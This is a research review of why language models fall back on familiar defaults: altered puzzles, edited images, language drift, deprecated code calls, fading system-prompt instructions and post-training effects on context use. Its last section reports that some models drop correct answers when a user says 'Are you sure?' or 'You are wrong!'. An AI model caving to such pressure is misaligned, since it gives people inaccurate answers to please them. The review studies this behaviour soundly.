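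Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of two open models to distinguish prompts where the requirement applied from prompts where it did not. The classifiers were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The paper concludes that the models know the requirement but fail to use it, although a classifier can also succeed by detecting other differences in wording. In a second experiment, the researchers copied the hidden state from a prompt that stated the requirement into one that did not. This moved Qwen strongly toward the right answer but left GPT-OSS-20B almost unchanged. The Qwen result shows that the model can use a stated requirement, but not that it had worked out an unstated one.

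### Familiar solutions to altered problems

In the car-wash question, the user leaves the decisive detail unstated. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested prompts that state it. They altered 34 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 50 from MATH500, a standard test set, adding conditions that changed both the solution and the answer. They also wrote 80 variants of ten well-known puzzles, most of them much easier than the originals. One variant of a classic rabbit-breeding puzzle starts with a pair that is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growing population.

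The researchers describe three ways in which the reasoning goes wrong:

- In interpretation overload, the model considers several readings of a plain condition and drifts away from the straightforward one.
- In input distrust, it assumes a typing or translation error. One model did this with the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, and then solved the Tower of Hanoi.
- In partial instruction attention, it follows only some of the instructions, typically the last or most prominent.

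To measure how far the old solution had taken over, they split each piece of reasoning into paragraphs and compared every paragraph with two reference solutions, one for the original problem and one for the altered problem. The comparison used embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The contamination ratio is

C = (paragraphs closer to the original solution) / (all paragraphs).

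The contamination ratio, C, is the share of paragraphs in the model's reasoning that are closer to the original solution than to the altered problem's solution. If 12 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original, C is 0.6. Accuracy hardly changed until C reached about 0.4, then fell sharply. In reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, contamination increased as the text went on. An ordinary user can't calculate C because it requires the correct solution to the altered problem.

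Jang and colleagues also separated misunderstanding from pattern-following by using another language model to judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt reflected the problem's conditions. The next table gives accuracy only for attempts that passed this check. Each cell lists a model's ordinary version first and its reasoning version second.

| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
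|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45%, 33% | 51%, 35% | 74%, 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46%, 24% | 55%, 27% | 74%, 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 55%, 49% | 61%, 49% | 66%, 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59%, 50% | 57%, 56% | 70%, 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58%, 57% | 42%, 40% | 80%, 66% |

The reasoning versions consistently did worse than the ordinary versions, though with so few problems the smaller differences may be due to chance. The clearest case is Qwen3-32B on the puzzles. Its reasoning version understood the conditions in 96% of attempts, compared with 84% for the ordinary version, but solved only 38% of the puzzles it had understood. The project page for *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* reports the same behavior in reasoning models of different sizes and in models trained with different reinforcement learning objectives.

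These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but they still show how skill and reversion can go together. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 73% of the original AIME problems and 30% of the altered ones. Making it stop reasoning early raised its score on the altered problems to 51% but cut its score on the originals to 29%. The long reasoning that helped with the original problems also gave the model more opportunity to revert to the original solution on the altered ones.

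### Counting what is usually there

Pictures provide a simpler test because anyone can see the right answer. Models usually gave the familiar number for the altered pictures of Vo and colleagues. Some of the worst results were for 91 animals with an added leg, where the five models gave the right number about 2% of the time. The models' image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers for the language model, probably did not cause these errors. In a separate test, a simple classifier trained on the output of such encoders counted legs with 95% accuracy. Removing the backgrounds from the altered pictures raised average accuracy over all seven picture types from 17% to 38%. Asking the models to check their answers or rely only on the image helped only slightly.

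*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) repeated the idea with newer models and more pictures. It used 554 pairs, each with a normal picture and an edited one, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The 16 models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026. With four options to choose from, the models averaged 91.6% accuracy on normal pictures and 49.5% on edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. On the edited pictures, 39.1% of the models' answers were the usual count and 11.4% were some other wrong number, so most errors were reversion.

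The 49.5% can't be compared directly with the 17% from 2025, because the two studies used different pictures and CounterCount has mostly small numbers to count. The multiple-choice format matters less, since accuracy without options was 46.8%. But the problem clearly persisted in the newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but got 47.5% on edited ones, while the much smaller open model Gemma 4 31B got 64.6%. The main test had reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open models raised their average by 3.8 points.

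Other tests in the paper suggest that recognising the animal or object triggers the usual count. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name was not responsible. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Warning the model that some images were digitally altered and that it should count only what it saw also raised accuracy. Models reverted to the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with a part removed and 22–36% of those with a part added.

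### Known facts about two scientists

These experiments assume the model has the relevant knowledge or test it on normal versions of the same material. Hu and colleagues checked the model's knowledge of each relevant fact separately. Their test set, TrapQA, includes 2,925 questions, called Scientist QA, that each ask the model to choose between two similar scientists. To find the pairs, the team compared the Wikipedia-based profiles of 9,090 scientists and kept the most similar ones. For each pair, Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fits both scientists, followed by one fact that rules out only one of them.

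One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave a named lecture, belonged to the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and Einstein is ruled out because he received the prize. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. They also repeated the main question with both men's profiles in the prompt. No model could search the web.

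| Model and amount of reasoning | Errors, names only | Errors where both facts were known | Share of errors with both facts known | Errors with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45% | 0% |
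| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 61% | 0.17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55% | 3.38% |

"Known" means the model answered the separate question correctly. Between 36% and 80% of the errors occurred even though the model had both facts right. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions.

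Lucky guesses can't explain many of these cases. A model that guessed both facts at random would get both wrong as often as both right, and both were wrong in at most 5.5% of errors. A model may sometimes have known one fact and guessed the other, but either fact is enough to choose between the scientists. The paper also takes the 5.5% as an upper limit on errors from complete ignorance. This is less convincing, because one correct answer is always yes and the other no, so a model that knows neither fact and says yes to both gets exactly one right.

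Missing facts still made errors more likely. With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist in 37% of cases where it had got at least one fact wrong, compared with 6% where it had both right. Cases with a wrong fact made up 13% of all questions but 47% of the errors, so an error by this model was some evidence of a gap in its knowledge. An error by DeepSeek without reasoning was almost no evidence of a gap, since cases with a wrong fact made up 40% of its questions and 45% of its errors.

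Hu and colleagues found that models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, as measured by Wikipedia page views, page length and external links. This held in all eight settings and is the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning erred on 8.2% of questions where the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% of the rest. For Claude with low reasoning, the rates were 17.4% and 34.2%. A likely reason is that models know more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out. The researchers suggest that models are drawn to the wrong scientist by particular associations, such as with an award or a university, rather than by fame. They did not measure how often these associations occur in training text, so the frequency argument has not been tested directly.

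They also did not report which scientist a model would name without the decisive fact, so it is unclear how many of the errors are reversion. A model with no firm preference would also choose the wrong person some of the time.

The errors were hard to detect from the model's own output. Hu and colleagues tested three methods on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that measure uncertainty, for instance by checking whether repeated answers disagree. Their AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.58, barely better than guessing, and methods that read the hidden states reached at most 0.66. A checker that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles reached 0.99, but it used information that the other methods lacked.

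### Whether a warning is still useful

A user who knows the decisive detail can immediately recognise when a model has followed a familiar pattern instead. Someone who wants to wash their car, asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash, and is told to walk knows the answer is wrong because the car has to be there. They don't need to know what was in the training data, so noticing the reversion is useful here even if it doesn't show whether data was missing.

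A user who doesn't know the detail has much weaker evidence of an error, because the familiar answer is usually right. In CounterCount, models gave the usual count for 91.6% of normal pictures and 39.1% of edited ones. If half of a user's pictures were edited, a usual count would be wrong 30% of the time. If one picture in a hundred were edited, it would be wrong 0.4% of the time, so if every familiar answer triggered a warning, almost all the warnings would be false.

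Changing the detail and asking again works better. The two versions of a CORE-100 scenario have opposite right answers, so a model that gives the same answer to both must get one wrong. Going by each model's most frequent answer, Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 19 of the 100 scenarios and Llama 4 Scout in 58. The user needs to know which detail should reverse the answer, but not what either right answer is.

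These errors are more informative about other problems of the same form, and aren't a good reason to distrust the model on the whole subject. Models that miscounted the legs of altered animals knew how many legs the normal ones have, and more training text about normal animals might only strengthen the default. In CORE-100, eight of the ten models were least accurate on problems where something had to be present, so a model that overlooks the need for the car at a car wash may well overlook it at a tyre shop too, however much it knows about tyres.

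This failure also differs from missing data in that the user can often remedy it by stating the requirement outright. In CORE-100, doing so raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points for the three models it helped most, and by at most 7 points for the rest, compared with adding an irrelevant clause.

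## Returning to defaults in languages, code and long conversations

In a longer task, a model may meet a requirement at first, or only in part, and then return to its defaults. A user who asks for answers in Korean may start getting English, one who asks for code that works with the current version of a library may get an outdated function, and one who asks for a strict tutor may get ordinary chatbot prose. Users have many chances to notice these slips, but the slips would be a useful warning only if they became more common as training data got scarcer and the output also got worse. None of the studies discussed here measured data volume, reversion and accuracy on the same items, so the evidence for each link comes from different studies.

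### Slipping into another language

Language confusion occurs when a model answers in a language the user did not ask for. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, measured it with 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. Some prompts are written in the language the answer should be in, while others ask in English for an answer in another language. A language-identification program checks each line of the response, and the main score is the line-level pass rate:

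LPR = (responses with every line in the requested language) / (all responses).

Under line-level pass rate (LPR), a single English line in a long Korean answer makes the whole answer a failure. If the wrong lines are in the model's default language, 1 − LPR is that default's resistance. The default is usually English. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that most answers that drifted from the requested language were in English, even when the documents in the prompt were in another language.

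The table gives pass rates for prompts written in the language of the expected answer.

| Model | Spanish | German | Chinese | Korean | Indonesian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 31% | 8% | 0% | 21% | 23% |
| Mistral Large | 99% | 98% | 66% | 64% | 31% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 94% | 99% |

Scarce data cannot explain all of this. German and Chinese are among the best-represented languages on the web, yet Llama 3 usually failed to stay in them. Post-training had a much larger effect. On six languages, including Arabic, Korean and Chinese, the base version of Llama 2 70B averaged a pass rate of 98.5%, compared with 6.0% for the chat version. The base model had evidently been trained on enough text in these languages to write in them.

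Marchisio and colleagues confirmed this by fine-tuning the base version of another model, Command R. Fine-tuning on English examples alone lowered its pass rate from 86% to 78%. When one example in ten was in another language, the rate rose to 98%.

In a very small test of 15 Chinese responses from Command R, the model switched into English nine times. At these points its probabilities were spread more evenly over possible next words, with an average entropy (a measure of that spread) of 1.23, against 0.36 elsewhere. This fits the idea that models revert when they are uncertain. But a model may be uncertain about how to phrase something it knows well, so a switch is weak evidence about whether the facts in the answer are correct.

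### Scarce languages and the quality of the work

Researchers disagree about whether language confusion rises as data get scarcer. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) states that it is more common in languages with few resources. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on the same 15 languages and found no strong relationship between confusion and a language's share of web text. They did find more confusion in languages not written in the Latin alphabet.

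Both may be right, because these 15 languages do not include any with very few resources. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked five recent models for long texts in 141 languages, grouped into six classes by available resources. All five models nearly always stayed in the requested language in the class with the most resources, and their rates were similar in the middle classes. They differed widely in the two classes with the fewest resources, shown here with two measures of quality. The translation score measures overlap with a reference translation and runs from 0 to 100.

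| Model | Stayed in language: scarcest class | Stayed in language: next scarcest | Translation from English | Working code from prompts in many languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89% | 91% | 31.0 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 91% | 30.0 | 86% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 77% | 71% | 25.0 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 88% | 35.4 | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 86% | 27.6 | 65% |

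Part of the shortfall is measurement error, because the program that identified the language recognised only 90% of genuine samples from the scarcest class. But it did no worse on that class than on the other languages overall, so its errors probably don't explain why the models did worse on scarce languages.

This is the best evidence that reversion to a dominant language rises with scarcity, although a text could also fail by slipping into a closely related language. The link with quality is weaker. GPT-5.4 was the best translator but left the requested language more often than three of the other models. The two quality columns average about 200 languages, so they can't show whether quality fell in the languages where confusion rose.

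*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) compared language use with performance on customer-service tasks. Three models acted as agents for shops, airlines and telephone companies. They completed 62% of tasks when everything was in English. When the conversation, tools and company policies were all translated, they completed 58% in Chinese, 51–52% in Vietnamese, Indonesian and Filipino, and 45% in Thai.

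The share of turns in the expected language was almost unrelated to the agents' reliability, with a rank correlation of 0.07 over 168 runs. Reliability was measured as the chance that three attempts at a task all succeed, divided by the chance that one does. An agent that solves few tasks can score well on this measure if it solves the same ones each time, so the result does not directly test whether agents that slip into English make more mistakes. Philippy and colleagues compared language confusion with task performance and found no link that held across tasks and models.

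Reverting to English may even make an answer more accurate. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) cites evidence that models reason less well in low-resource languages. Training that rewards only a correct final answer would therefore encourage models to switch to English, even when the user cannot read it.

A scoring method can hide this by counting an answer in the wrong language as factually wrong. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) recommend counting answers in the wrong script separately from answers with the wrong meaning. Otherwise, language confusion would predict errors partly because it is scored as an error.

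### Outdated functions in code

Programmers rely on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that change between versions. When developers replace a function, they usually mark the old one as deprecated, meaning it still works, but a later version will remove it. For example, the machine learning library PyTorch replaced `torch.lstsq` with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021.

After a function is replaced, models that write code may keep using the old one because years of existing code contain it. The training data is outdated rather than scarce, since a model may have seen thousands of examples, most of them from before the change.

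Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, tested seven models on 145 such replacements in eight Python libraries. They collected 28,125 real functions that called either the old or the new version, cut each one off just before the call, and had the models write the next line. Their main measure is

deprecated usage rate = (old calls) / (old calls + new calls).

Among completions that used either the old or the new call, 25–37% used the old one overall. The rate was 70–90% when the preceding code came from a function with the old call, and 9–18% when it came from one with the new call. Only the 9–18% range clearly measures reversion, because in the other case the model was continuing in the style of the code it had been given. These rates exclude the 77–91% of completions that used neither version.

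The differences between libraries help separate scarce data from outdated data. The first two columns of this table come from the number of functions the researchers found for each library.

| Library | Functions found | New calls per old call | Deprecated usage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 163 | 0.6 | 40–100% |
| pandas | 138 | 1.0 | 30–80% |
| scikit-learn | 2,182 | 1.2 | under 20% |
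| PyTorch | 11,132 | 1.4 | 50–70% |
| seaborn | 2,233 | 1.5 | 20–60% |
| TensorFlow | 6,321 | 3.2 | under 25% |
| NumPy | 3,555 | 5.3 | under 20% |
| SciPy | 1,703 | 6.0 | 30–50% |

The number of examples of a library doesn't, on its own, predict well how often models will use its old calls. Models often used old calls in the two libraries with the fewest examples, but also in PyTorch, which had the most. The ratio of new calls to old ones is a somewhat better predictor, though scikit-learn and SciPy are exceptions. Some of that relationship comes from the design. The prompts were drawn from the same functions as the ratio, so a library with many old calls also had many prompts that invited an old call.

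Wang and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that some replacement functions appear in nearly the same surrounding code as the functions they replaced. For example, PyTorch moved many functions to a new location without changing how programmers use them, so the preceding code gives a model little indication of which version to choose.

Across all eight libraries, new calls outnumbered old ones by about two to one. This counts against the simplest version of the outdated-data explanation, in which the new function is rare. However, the researchers counted code available when they searched, and a model trained earlier would have seen fewer new calls.

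The models seemed to know the new functions. Swapping in the new function's name and letting an open model finish the line repaired more than 85% of the outdated completions, and the results were acceptably similar to the original code. Pointing the model to the new function in the prompt worked less well.

Better models did not revert less often, either. In the CodeGen family, increasing the size from 350 million to 6 billion parameters raised the share of completions that used either the old or the new function from 11% to 23%, but the deprecated usage rate also rose, from 25% to 34%. An old call is a good reason to check whether the rest of the code suits the installed version of the library, but it is weak evidence that the model knows little about the library.

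### Python as the default choice

When a prompt names no programming language, the model's choice shows its default. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models to start five kinds of project for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

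This isn't reversion, because the prompts did not ask for another language. But when the researchers asked the models which languages would be best for each project, only 7 of the 40 top recommendations matched the language the model used most. As with the car wash, the models could state the relevant consideration when asked directly but did not act on it.

Responses also favored established libraries. For web servers, 88% used Flask, released in 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, which was released in 2018 and has recently been spreading faster. Outdated training data could explain this, since more old code uses Flask, but a programmer might also choose Flask because it is well tested.

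Data volume may not fully explain the preference for Python. Twist and colleagues point out that Python only recently became the most used language on GitHub, a large public store of code. They suspect that model developers favour it when they select training text or during post-training. The study did not measure whether code in rarely used languages contains more errors, or whether models asked for such a language revert to Python. Those results would test whether reversion is a warning of unreliable output.

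### Instructions that fade over a conversation

Developers usually set a chatbot's role or style in a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how long such instructions last in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts, such as an instruction to always reply in French. At each round, they replaced the last message with a test question and used a short program to score whether the reply still followed the instruction.

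On average over 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its instructions less and less, and GPT-3.5 also drifted from its instructions within eight rounds. A lack of training data is an unlikely cause, because a model that replies in French in the first round was trained on enough French to do so, and its training hasn't changed by the eighth.

Li and colleagues suspected attention, the mechanism by which a model weights the earlier text when producing each new token. The weights add up to 1, so a longer conversation leaves less for the system prompt. If a model spread its attention evenly, an instruction of 100 tokens would receive 10% of it after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000. In a smaller Llama 2 model, however, they found that the system prompt's share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

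They acknowledge that this shows only that attention and obedience fade together. But a method that increases attention to the system prompt did help, which supports a causal link. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) cites a more direct test of the prompt's influence, in which researchers calculated the probability of one fixed text under different prompts. The prompt made less difference as the text went on.

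A model can also drift from its instruction toward something other than its default. In the conversations between two copies, the model under test gradually began to follow its partner's instruction. A user who saw it abandon French for cheerful remarks might wrongly attribute the change to its training rather than to the conversation.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested whether models return to their defaults. They gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, and continued the conversations for more than 100 rounds. They also ran each model without a role to measure its default behaviour.

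The role-playing models became more like the default on several measures. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's traits and toward those of the model without a role. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the role-playing models from the default. The roles faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans, than when they interviewed the character. Even the longest conversations fitted easily within the models' context limits, so the instruction to play the role was still in the text.

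As the roles faded, answers about the character got worse, but some other answers improved. The models initially gave poorer general answers in character than without a role, but this gap gradually closed in the interview conversations. The models also refused more harmful requests, as they did by default. Reversion was therefore a sign that the role was failing, but it sometimes accompanied better performance on other tasks. The characters were all well documented, so the experiment does not show whether obscure roles fade faster.

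Long tasks can also fail without any return to a default. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps and found that each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. Padding the context with extra text lowered success but did not make this decline significantly steeper, while shortening the context did make it steeper. The paper attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps rather than the length of the text. Because the study measured task success and not whether agents kept following an early instruction, fading attention could still be a cause of lost roles. But its results are a reason not to blame text length for every late failure.

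Long conversations can also move a model away from its default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal states over conversations of up to 15 turns, with no role assigned. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about users' emotional problems or the nature of AI.

If a model stops following an instruction during a long conversation, the user can repeat the instruction to test whether length caused the lapse. If the model complies again, it had the ability all along, and the lapse is no reason to think that its training data on the subject were scarce. If it fails even when given the instruction at the start of a new conversation, length can't be the cause, and a lack of training data is one of several remaining explanations.

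## How chat training and wording change resistance

A model's resistance can change even when the fact, the model's knowledge of it and the length of the conversation stay the same. Prompt wording and post-training are two common causes.

The broadest evidence on the effects of chat training and wording comes from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), which repeats an experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023). The prompts state a false fact and then ask about it, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Yu and colleagues found that models more often answered with the capital they had learned in training when the country's name was common in the training text. But they tested only capitals, one wording and small models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters,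 adding the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They also added five kinds of fact: athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' founders, companies' headquarters and countries' official languages.

### Where the frequency effect disappears

To test whether models keep the stored capital more often for frequently mentioned countries, the researchers sorted 218 countries into ten groups by how often their names appear in general web, Wikipedia and news text. They counted a model as showing this effect if the rank correlation between frequency and keeping the stored capital was at least 0.3, and if the model kept the stored capital at least 5 percentage points more often in the most common group than in the rarest. Seventeen of the 31 models showed the effect. Pythia 12B kept the stored capital for 11% of prompts in the rarest group and 75% in the most common. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model in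 the study, the figures were 11% and 9%.

Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for why the effect is missing in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B. Models trained on far more text may learn even rarely mentioned countries so well that frequency stops mattering. Qwen3 was reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. Alternatively, general word frequency may not closely match word frequency in Qwen3's training text, which is not public.

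Their detailed results complicate both readings. The four smallest Qwen3 base models reportedly trained on the same amount of text, yet they show some of the strongest frequency effects, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.72. A large training corpus therefore does not remove the effect in small models. If the Qwen3 models share a corpus, the word counts also can't be a generally bad guide to it. Qwen3-14B kept the stored capital for at most 2.4% of prompts in any group, which left little room for an effect to show. But its base version kept it for 21–32% of prompts in every group and showed no effect either. The best explanation is probably that a model needs both a lot of text and enough parameters to store rare countries as firmly as common ones.

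In that case, resistance would stop differing between rare and common subjects as models improve, at least for facts as well documented as capitals. A subject's popularity still mattered for recent commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, which included much more obscure subjects.

### One fact in five wordings

Fouilhé and colleagues also changed only the wording of the question, keeping the false statement the same. With the original question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B preferred the stored capital for 0.0% of prompts. When the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of [country] is", it did so for 95.0%. Without "Of course", the figure was 71.0%. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2% between the first two wordings. A user who saw only one of these prompts would badly misjudge how firmly the model holds the fact, although "Of course" suggests that the answer is common knowledge, so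 a careful reader might also respond to it.

Irrelevant text made some models much more likely to follow the false statement and others much less likely. With a 128-token passage about plant cells between the statement and the question, Pythia 2.8B followed the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same passage lowered the rate by 28 points for Qwen3-4B and by 39 points for the smallest Ministral base model.

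A model that gives the wrong answer named in a prompt may be copying the name rather than responding to the statement's meaning. Pythia 12B chose the named city for 51% of prompts when the statement was that a wrong city, such as London, was the capital, and for 9% when the statement was that the city was *not* the capital. The smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, chose the named city about 96% of the time with or without "not", so it was evidently copying the name.

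### Opposite effects of post-training

The next table shows how post-training changed the rate at which models kept the stored answer, in percentage points relative to the base versions. Ministral-3 has two post-trained versions, one for following instructions and one for reasoning.

| Kind of fact | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
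| Athletes' sports | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Books' authors | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Companies' headquarters | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Companies' founders | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| Average | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

These averages combine very different results across model sizes. For book authorship, post-training lowered the rate by 60 points for Qwen3-8B but raised it by 7 for Qwen3-14B. The models also received plain text without the usual chat formatting and could write only ten tokens, which is a poor test of a reasoning model, so the figures may differ in a chat window.

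The direction of the change can differ even between generations of one model family. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave three small base models and their instruction-tuned versions the same prompts, drawn from the same collection of facts. When the prompt contained a single false sentence, tuning cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B followed it from 65% to 22%. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 also followed the text less after tuning. About 70% of the Qwen prompts were about which sport an athlete plays, and post-training made Qwen3 follow the text more on facts of this kind. When the same false claim appeared in a longer, more coherent passage, the tuned models followed it 88–99% of the time, nearly as often as the base models.

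The mix of examples in post-training may explain why the direction varies. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked three models during instruction tuning. Reliance on the supplied text first rose and then fell, while scores on standard tests kept improving. For Llama 2 7B, reliance rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. The researchers attribute this pattern to two kinds of training examples. Some can be answered only from the text, such as which instrument an unknown Emmy played. Others come with a text that repeats what the model already knows, such as that Einstein played the violin. In their account, the unknown facts produce larger errors at first, which trains the model to use the text. It can then reduce its remaining errors by using its memory.

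Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, tuned three base models on the same instructions, either with or without supporting passages. When a question came with a contradicting text, the models tuned with passages gave the text's answer 71–75% of the time, compared with 54–61% for the others. A developer's choice of training examples can therefore change how much a model resists a text, even if the subject is no better or worse documented.

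### A stance produced by training

Post-training can also make a default hard to override. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used questions about everyday decisions whose two answers express opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side at a time. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. At first they could still answer from the other side when told to, but they lost this ability with more training.

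The models increasingly failed even to identify which answer expressed the other side. For Llama 3.1, both abilities fell to nearly zero. A little extra training on identifying the answers then brought both above 90%, though the model largely kept its trained default. The resistance came from one-sided training, since the quick recovery suggests that the original training text had covered the other side well enough.

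A short formula shows how a slight preference can become a strong default. Suppose that reinforcement learning gives answers on one side a reward higher by Δ, and that β measures how freely training lets the model depart from its starting version. With ideal training,

odds of the favoured side after training = odds before × exp(βΔ).

If a model starts at even odds, with Δ = 0.5 and β = 10, the odds become 148 to 1, and the other side appears in less than 1% of answers.

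Reinforcement learning can also lower resistance when changing course earns a reward. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on puzzle games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but if the lock has changed, only another tool works. If 5% of locks change, the probability of a changed lock is 21% after one failure with the key and 57% after two. Switching tools is more likely to open the chest once this probability exceeds 44%.

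Before reinforcement learning, the models switched at close to these probabilities, 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Afterwards, they switched 10% and 77% of the time. Training made them more resistant to weak evidence and less resistant to strong evidence.

The result was different when the original games seldom showed a timely switch. When at most one of 232 such decisions showed one, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and reinforcement learning made switching even rarer. With four or eight times as much training, most runs did learn it. Scarce data did cause resistance here. The models had seen plenty of games with the key and the chest, but few examples of switching.

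### The same knowledge in different tasks

The task also affects whether a model uses information from its training. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified answers that each of six models gave consistently across several phrasings. They then put the same facts into different tasks, with passages that agreed with the model's answer or contradicted it. Contradictions made little difference when a model only had to copy a sentence from the passage.

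The passage's content mattered much more when the model had to ignore it and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and only 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, did not fully work either. GPT-5.2 was then about 31 points less accurate with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that matched its own answer. Telling a model which source to use therefore does not reliably separate its stored knowledge from what it has just read, although such instructions worked much better against the single sentences in Jeripity Venkata's test.

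### Doubt, contradiction and confidence hints

A user can challenge an answer without supplying a text that contradicts it. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!". The table shows how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong.

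| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": corrected | "Are you sure?": spoiled | "You are wrong!": corrected | "You are wrong!": spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 | 72 | 11 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with almost the same accuracy but reacted to the challenges in opposite ways. GPT-5.2 changed 54% of its right answers when asked if it was sure and 23% when told it was wrong. For Claude, the figures were 7% and 71%. Someone who treated a changed answer as a sign of error would wrongly distrust many of GPT-5.2's answers after the first challenge and many of Claude's after the second. The study had no neutral follow-up, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between attempts. It also did not count wrong answers that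 changed to other wrong answers, so readers cannot work out from the table how often a changed answer had originally been wrong.

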